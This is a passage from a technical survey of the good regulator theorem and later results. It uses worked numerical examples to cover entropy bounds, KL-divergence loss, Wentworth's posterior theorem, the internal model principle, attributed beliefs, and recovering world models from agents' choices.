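The inferred minimum can be far below the amount of information the regulator actually has. In one of Altair and Harwood's examples, a computer picks a five-bit string at random and the regulator tries to guess it. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. The blind maximum is 1 bit, which a regulator achieves by always guessing 11111 when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or 11111. A regulator that sees the first four bits and always guesses that the fifth is 1 lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17 bits. Subtracting the blind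 maximum, an observer can infer that the regulator has at least 1.17 bits of information, although it actually has 4.

The observer can infer more from a better-chosen test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the regulator always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the observer can infer at least 3 bits. Changing the system so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000 also helps. The blind maximum then falls to zero, and the observer can infer all 4 bits from the same test.

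The inference fails completely when a plug is available. Adding one to the four-state example raises the blind maximum from 0 to 2 bits, because the plug sends all four states to the same outcome. No regulator can remove more than 2 bits, since four states have at most 2 bits of entropy. The regulator that copies the state still uses 2 bits of information, but the bound now gives only I(S;R) ≥ 0, which holds for any regulator.

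The plug has this effect even if the regulator never uses it. An observer who knows that the regulator never plugs can leave the plug out when calculating B, because the proof involves only the actions the regulator takes. The blind maximum then returns to zero, and the observer can infer the full 2 bits. But the observer then has to know something about the regulator's actions, and the method was attractive because it didn't require that.

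The method can reveal only information about the state. In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study the separate question of how much a policy reveals about the way a system works.

### Measuring distance from a goal

A plug weakens the bound because any steady outcome, even a bad one, has low entropy. Touchette and Lloyd noted that other applications might need other measures, such as the distance between the actual distribution of outcomes and a target distribution. A 2026 theorem from Dovetail Research uses a measure of this kind.

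The theorem starts from a goal distribution g, which specifies how often each outcome should occur. A regulator's loss in state s is

L(s) = Σ g(z) log₂ [g(z) / p(z|s)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when the outcomes occur exactly as often as the goal requires, and infinite when the regulator never produces an outcome that the goal includes. Let L be the average of L(s) over the states, and let L_blind be the smallest average loss that any blind regulator can achieve from the same starting distribution. Then

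L_blind − L ≤ I(S;R) + correction

The correction is at most a constant times √L, and the constant depends on the starting distribution.

Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, so the weather has 1 bit of entropy. A woman can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. Her goal is to go out suitably equipped for the weather, and any other outcome is a failure. Staying at home always produces failure, so it reduces the entropy by the full 1 bit without any information about the weather. If she instead succeeds 99% of the time in either kind of weather, the outcome has 0.08 bits of entropy and the reduction is 0.92 bits. Because this is less than 1 bit, Touchette and Lloyd's bound doesn't imply that she has any information about the weather.

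When loss is measured by distance from the goal, staying at home has infinite loss, and so does always taking the umbrella, because that fails on every dry day. The best blind policy is to toss a coin for the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. Randomness can therefore help a blind regulator under this measure, though it never helps when the measure is entropy. The woman who succeeds 99% of the time has a loss of 0.01 bits, which is 0.99 bits less than the best blind policy.

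The theorem needs a correction because her 0.99-bit advantage can exceed her information about the weather. If her only mistakes are to carry the umbrella on dry days and leave it behind on wet ones, her action and the weather share only 0.92 bits of information. Even with the correction, the theorem implies that she has some information. If she never failed, L and the correction would both be zero, and the theorem would require the full 1 bit.

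The goal need not be a single outcome. A good poker player has to vary how she plays the same hand, because opponents can exploit a predictable player. Measuring control by entropy would penalize that variety, but a goal distribution can include it. The baseline, L_blind, is also easier to calculate than B. As long as every outcome in the goal is achievable, one can approximate L_blind by starting with equal probabilities for all the actions and repeatedly adjusting them, whereas finding B can require searching over every possible starting distribution. The main drawback is that the correction can cancel a mediocre regulator's whole advantage, so the theorem is most useful for regulators that come close to their goal.

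## When a good regulator must hold a model

A regulator's action can carry full information about the system's state even if the regulator is only a length of wire. John Wentworth therefore looked for conditions under which something inside the regulator must represent the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he first proved a weaker result about the regulator's behaviour, then a stronger one about what it stores.

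### Acting on the posterior

The weaker result drops Conant and Ashby's assumption that the regulator sees the state. It sees an observation X, such as a sensor reading, which may leave S uncertain. Wentworth also replaced low entropy with high expected utility. After observing x, the regulator should choose the action r that maximises

Σ p(s|x) U(s,r)

where the sum runs over the states and U(s,r) is the average utility of action r in state s. The observation enters this formula only through p(s|x), the posterior. If a barometer and a weather forecast both put the chance of rain at 80%, a gardener has no reason to respond to them differently. Wentworth, like Conant and Ashby, counted needless differences in behaviour as complexity. The simplest optimal regulator's action therefore depends on X only through the posterior.

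Such a regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior and then discarded the observation. As with the 1970 theorem, though, it does not have to carry out these steps internally.

Wentworth wasn't sure that the result holds when the aim is minimum entropy. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose its action for each observation separately, but one that minimises entropy can't. In the four-state example, the crude sensor only distinguishes {0, 1} from {2, 3}. After a reading of {2, 3}, action 2 leads to outcome 0 or 1 and action 3 leads to outcome 3 or 0, so each leaves 1 bit of entropy. But if the regulator takes action 0 after a reading of {0, 1}, which also leads to outcome 0 or 1, then action 2 keeps the overall entropy at 1 bit and action 3 raises it to 1.5 bits.

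Alfred Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result holds anyway, even if the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose that after some observation the regulator plays r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. Let P₁ be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always played r₁ after that observation, and P₂ the distribution if it always played r₂, with the rest of its policy unchanged. The actual distribution is

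q P₁ + (1 − q) P₂

A mixture of two different distributions always has more entropy than whichever of the two has less, so the regulator does better by committing to one action. If the two distributions are the same, randomizing makes no difference. The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior, because a regulator that responds to them differently is in effect mixing two actions.

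### What the regulator has to remember

Wentworth's main theorem adds a delay. The observation X arrives early, and the regulator keeps only a summary of it, M. Later a second input, Y, determines which task the regulator faces, and the regulator chooses its action from M and Y alone. Y is independent of both X and S. The theorem has four main premises:

- The regulator maximises expected utility exactly.
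- X is no longer available when Y arrives, so anything the regulator uses from X must be in M.
- M contains no more information than optimal action requires.
- The tasks are varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different actions in at least one task.

It follows that M is equivalent to the posterior over S. Two observations produce the same M exactly when they produce the same posterior.

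The proof is short. If two observations give different posteriors, some task calls for different actions after them. The regulator can act differently only if M differs, so M must separate the two. If the posteriors are the same, the best actions are the same in every task, and an M that separated the observations would contain unnecessary information. (Wentworth assumed that there is only one optimal policy, to keep the proof simple, but says the conclusion survives without this.)

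Suppose that, given the observations, the probability that S = 1 is 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Later, someone offers the regulator a ticket that pays 1 if S = 1 and nothing otherwise. The table shows the expected profit from buying the ticket at two prices.

| Chance that S = 1 | Price 0.6 | Price 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| **0.8** | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| **0.95** | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If the price is always 0.6, the regulator should buy at 0.8 and 0.95 and refuse at 0.5, so M needs only two values, one for 0.5 and one for the rest. If the price may also be 0.9, M must separate all three, because at that price the regulator should buy at 0.95 and refuse at 0.8.

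M could contain one of three instructions, "never buy", "buy only at 0.6" or "always buy", instead of the posterior itself (0.5, 0.8 or 0.95). Someone who knew the three possible posteriors could work out from the instruction which one the regulator had reached, but the regulator might only be following the instruction. One reader of Wentworth's post argued that very different systems can lead to the same M, so the posterior can be recovered only from M together with the regulator's strategy. Wentworth described the theorem as a side project and was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system.

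Whether M is a model in the ordinary sense also depends on what S includes. If S is tomorrow's weather, M is only a forecast. If S includes lasting facts about how a system works, such as how fast a room loses heat, a posterior over S is much closer to what an engineer means by a model.

### How much depends on each premise

Exact optimality is the least realistic premise. Suppose the three observations in the ticket example are equally likely, and so are the two prices. The optimal regulator makes an average profit of 0.100 per round. A regulator whose M merges 0.8 with 0.95 does best by refusing every ticket at 0.9. It makes 0.092, which is 92% of the optimal profit, with a cruder M than the theorem requires. If the price were 0.9 only once in a thousand rounds, the loss would be negligible, but the theorem would still require M to separate all three posteriors. A designer who had to pay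 for memory would probably accept the loss.

Task variety is also a strong premise. The prices 0.6 and 0.9 can't distinguish a posterior of 0.7 from one of 0.8. If the observations could produce any probability, distinguishing every pair would require a possible price between any two. If S could be 1, 2 or 3 but every ticket paid only on 1, the regulator would never need to remember how likely 2 was compared with 3, whatever the prices. With less variety, M still has to contain whatever the tasks depend on, which may be a small part of the posterior.

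Without the premise of minimal information, M must still distinguish different posteriors, but it could be a complete recording of X. A regulator with enough memory could store the recording and do all its computation after Y arrived. The delay also matters, because if X were still available at the moment of action, the regulator wouldn't have to store anything.

A commenter on the post applied the theorem to neural networks, taking X as the training data, M as the network's weights, and Y as a new input received after training. The commenter concluded that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth called this basically correct, but added that someone would have to match the theorem's variables to each type of network, which he expected to be possible for most.

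This is a plausible prediction, but the theorem doesn't prove it for actual networks, because ordinary training doesn't find exactly optimal weights or the weights that hold the least information. The reader also acknowledged that the training tasks might not be varied enough. In that case, the weights would contain information about only the aspects of the world that mattered during training.

### Thermostats and the internal model principle

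An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at whatever temperature its user sets without modelling or learning anything, as a commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected. Researchers in artificial life have made a similar point with simple robots, such as Valentino Braitenberg's vehicles, whose sensors drive their motors directly.

Wentworth's theorem is consistent with these examples. Turning the dial changes the thermostat's task, but the thermostat senses the temperature when it acts, so it doesn't need to store information for later. By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't cover much of everyday regulation. Harwood conceded to the commenter that his own version was a toy model of little use to engineers, and he recommended the internal model principle for systems that run continuously.

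Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published that principle in the mid-1970s for linear systems. It concerns a controller that removes all lasting error despite persistent disturbances, even when the system's parameters change slightly. Such a controller must use feedback from the quantity it controls and contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbances and targets. Wonham (2018) states that, for "a very general class of systems", perfect regulation by error feedback requires an internal model, and perfect regulation that is robust to changes in the system requires both error feedback and an internal model. *The Internal Model Principle* explains a more abstract version, which Wonham developed separately from the traditional one.

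Integral control is the simplest example. Suppose it is 0°C outside and a room loses 0.1 kW for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, so keeping it at 20°C takes 2 kW. A controller that supplies 1 kW for each degree below the target lets the room settle at about 18.2°C, and one that supplies 4 kW per degree brings it to about 19.5°C. This kind of controller never reaches 20°C, because it would supply no heat at that temperature.

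An integral controller adds up the error over time and sets the heat in proportion to the running total. The total grows as long as the room is too cold. It can settle only when the error is zero, and by then it is large enough to keep the heater at the full 2 kW. If the insulation gets worse, the total rises until the room is back at 20°C. A heater fixed at 2 kW would also hold the room at 20°C, but only until the weather or the insulation changed.

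The internal model here is the running total, which stays constant when there is no error, just like the heat loss it offsets. Integral control wouldn't fully cancel a heat loss that rose and fell over 24 hours. For that, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period.

The principle answers only part of the objection. An on–off thermostat lets the temperature swing around the target, so it isn't a perfect regulator and needs no internal model. Where the principle does apply, the required model can contain very little. The running total matches the pattern of the disturbance over time but includes nothing about walls or weather.

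### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In reply, Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as its sensors respond. Their result also covers on–off thermostats.

The good set contains the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as success. A regulator is good if, from some starting point, the combined system stays in the good set forever. To show that a regulator is good, one finds a "regulating set" inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is there. The observer then uses the regulating set to attribute beliefs to the regulator. When the regulator is in a given state, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that state. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities.

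For example, a room might warm by one degree per step when its thermostat is on and cool by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches on at 19°C or below, switches off at 21°C or above, and otherwise stays as it is. The room then cycles between 19 and 21 degrees. The regulating set pairs "on" with 19 and 20, and "off" with 20 and 21, so an observer can say that a thermostat that is on believes the room is at 19 or 20.

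These beliefs change consistently. If the room is at 19 or 20 with the heater on, it must go to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the actual temperature. If the sensor reads 20, the thermostat leaves the heater on and its belief is still "19 or 20", although the reading would have justified certainty that the room was at 20. Virgo and colleagues allow for this by letting a regulator forget information.

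The theorem covers every good regulator in its framework, which only includes deterministic systems that move in discrete steps. It doesn't assume that the regulator can observe its whole environment. But the regulator's beliefs depend on which regulating set the observer picks. For example, if any temperature from 18 to 22 counts as good, the observer can also pair "on" with 18 and "off" with 22, and the same thermostat then has vaguer beliefs.

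The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and place many simple robots in between. They don't yet have a way to separate the trivial parts of an interpretation from the rest.

They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must start by building a model. This seems right because, by their own theorem, a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute suitable beliefs of this kind to it. Learning that a thermostat has such beliefs therefore tells us only that it regulates.

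### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An outsider can learn more from a regulator that has many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone can recover an approximate model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. This model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. It describes how the system works, which earlier theorems didn't require a model to do.

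The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

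Suppose we want to know p, the probability that pushing a certain door opens it. We have the agent push the door ten times and give it two ways to succeed. It can start with action A and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or start with action B and succeed if the door opens more than k times. Its first action shows which result it is pursuing.

If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so an optimal agent picks B when k is 6. The chance of at most seven is 62%, so it picks A when k is 7. The agent switches at the median number of openings. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from this number and divide by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred pushes, the estimate would be 0.695. A less capable agent might switch at the wrong point, but if δ is small, it can do so only where the two options are about equally likely to succeed.

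The error in the estimate is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

A hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201, because each push takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals. The bound is weaker for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is small for a door that opens 70% of the time but large for one that opens 1% of the time.

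Agents whose goals concern only the next state are exempt. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Given two doors, it will choose the first whether their chances of opening are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite can be inferred about any single transition probability from even an optimal agent of this kind. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. With longer goals, varying the threshold k shows what probability the agent's choices imply for the event, as varying the ticket price does in Wentworth's theorem.

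Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained. Using the deepest goals reduced the error for the most trained agents to 0.031. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. All these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model an agent is known to have, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

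The theorem doesn't imply that the agent uses its model to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The policy encodes the model in the sense that someone can calculate the model from the actions the policy chooses for enough different goals. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would encode a model in the same sense.

The competence assumption is also very demanding, because the either-or goals come close to testing the agent directly on p. The proof needs only a small family of such goals, but an agent could be good at useful work and bad at these. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) weakens this assumption by using goals with only two alternatives, such as getting one result several times in a row or avoiding it several times in a row.

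Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between A and B always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about p.

The theorem holds even if the agent can't see where it is. After its first action it can move at random, which eventually takes it back to the door as often as it needs. It uses its knowledge of p only to choose between A and B. The theorem still holds in this case because goals are defined by the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if agents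 had to reach their goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal.
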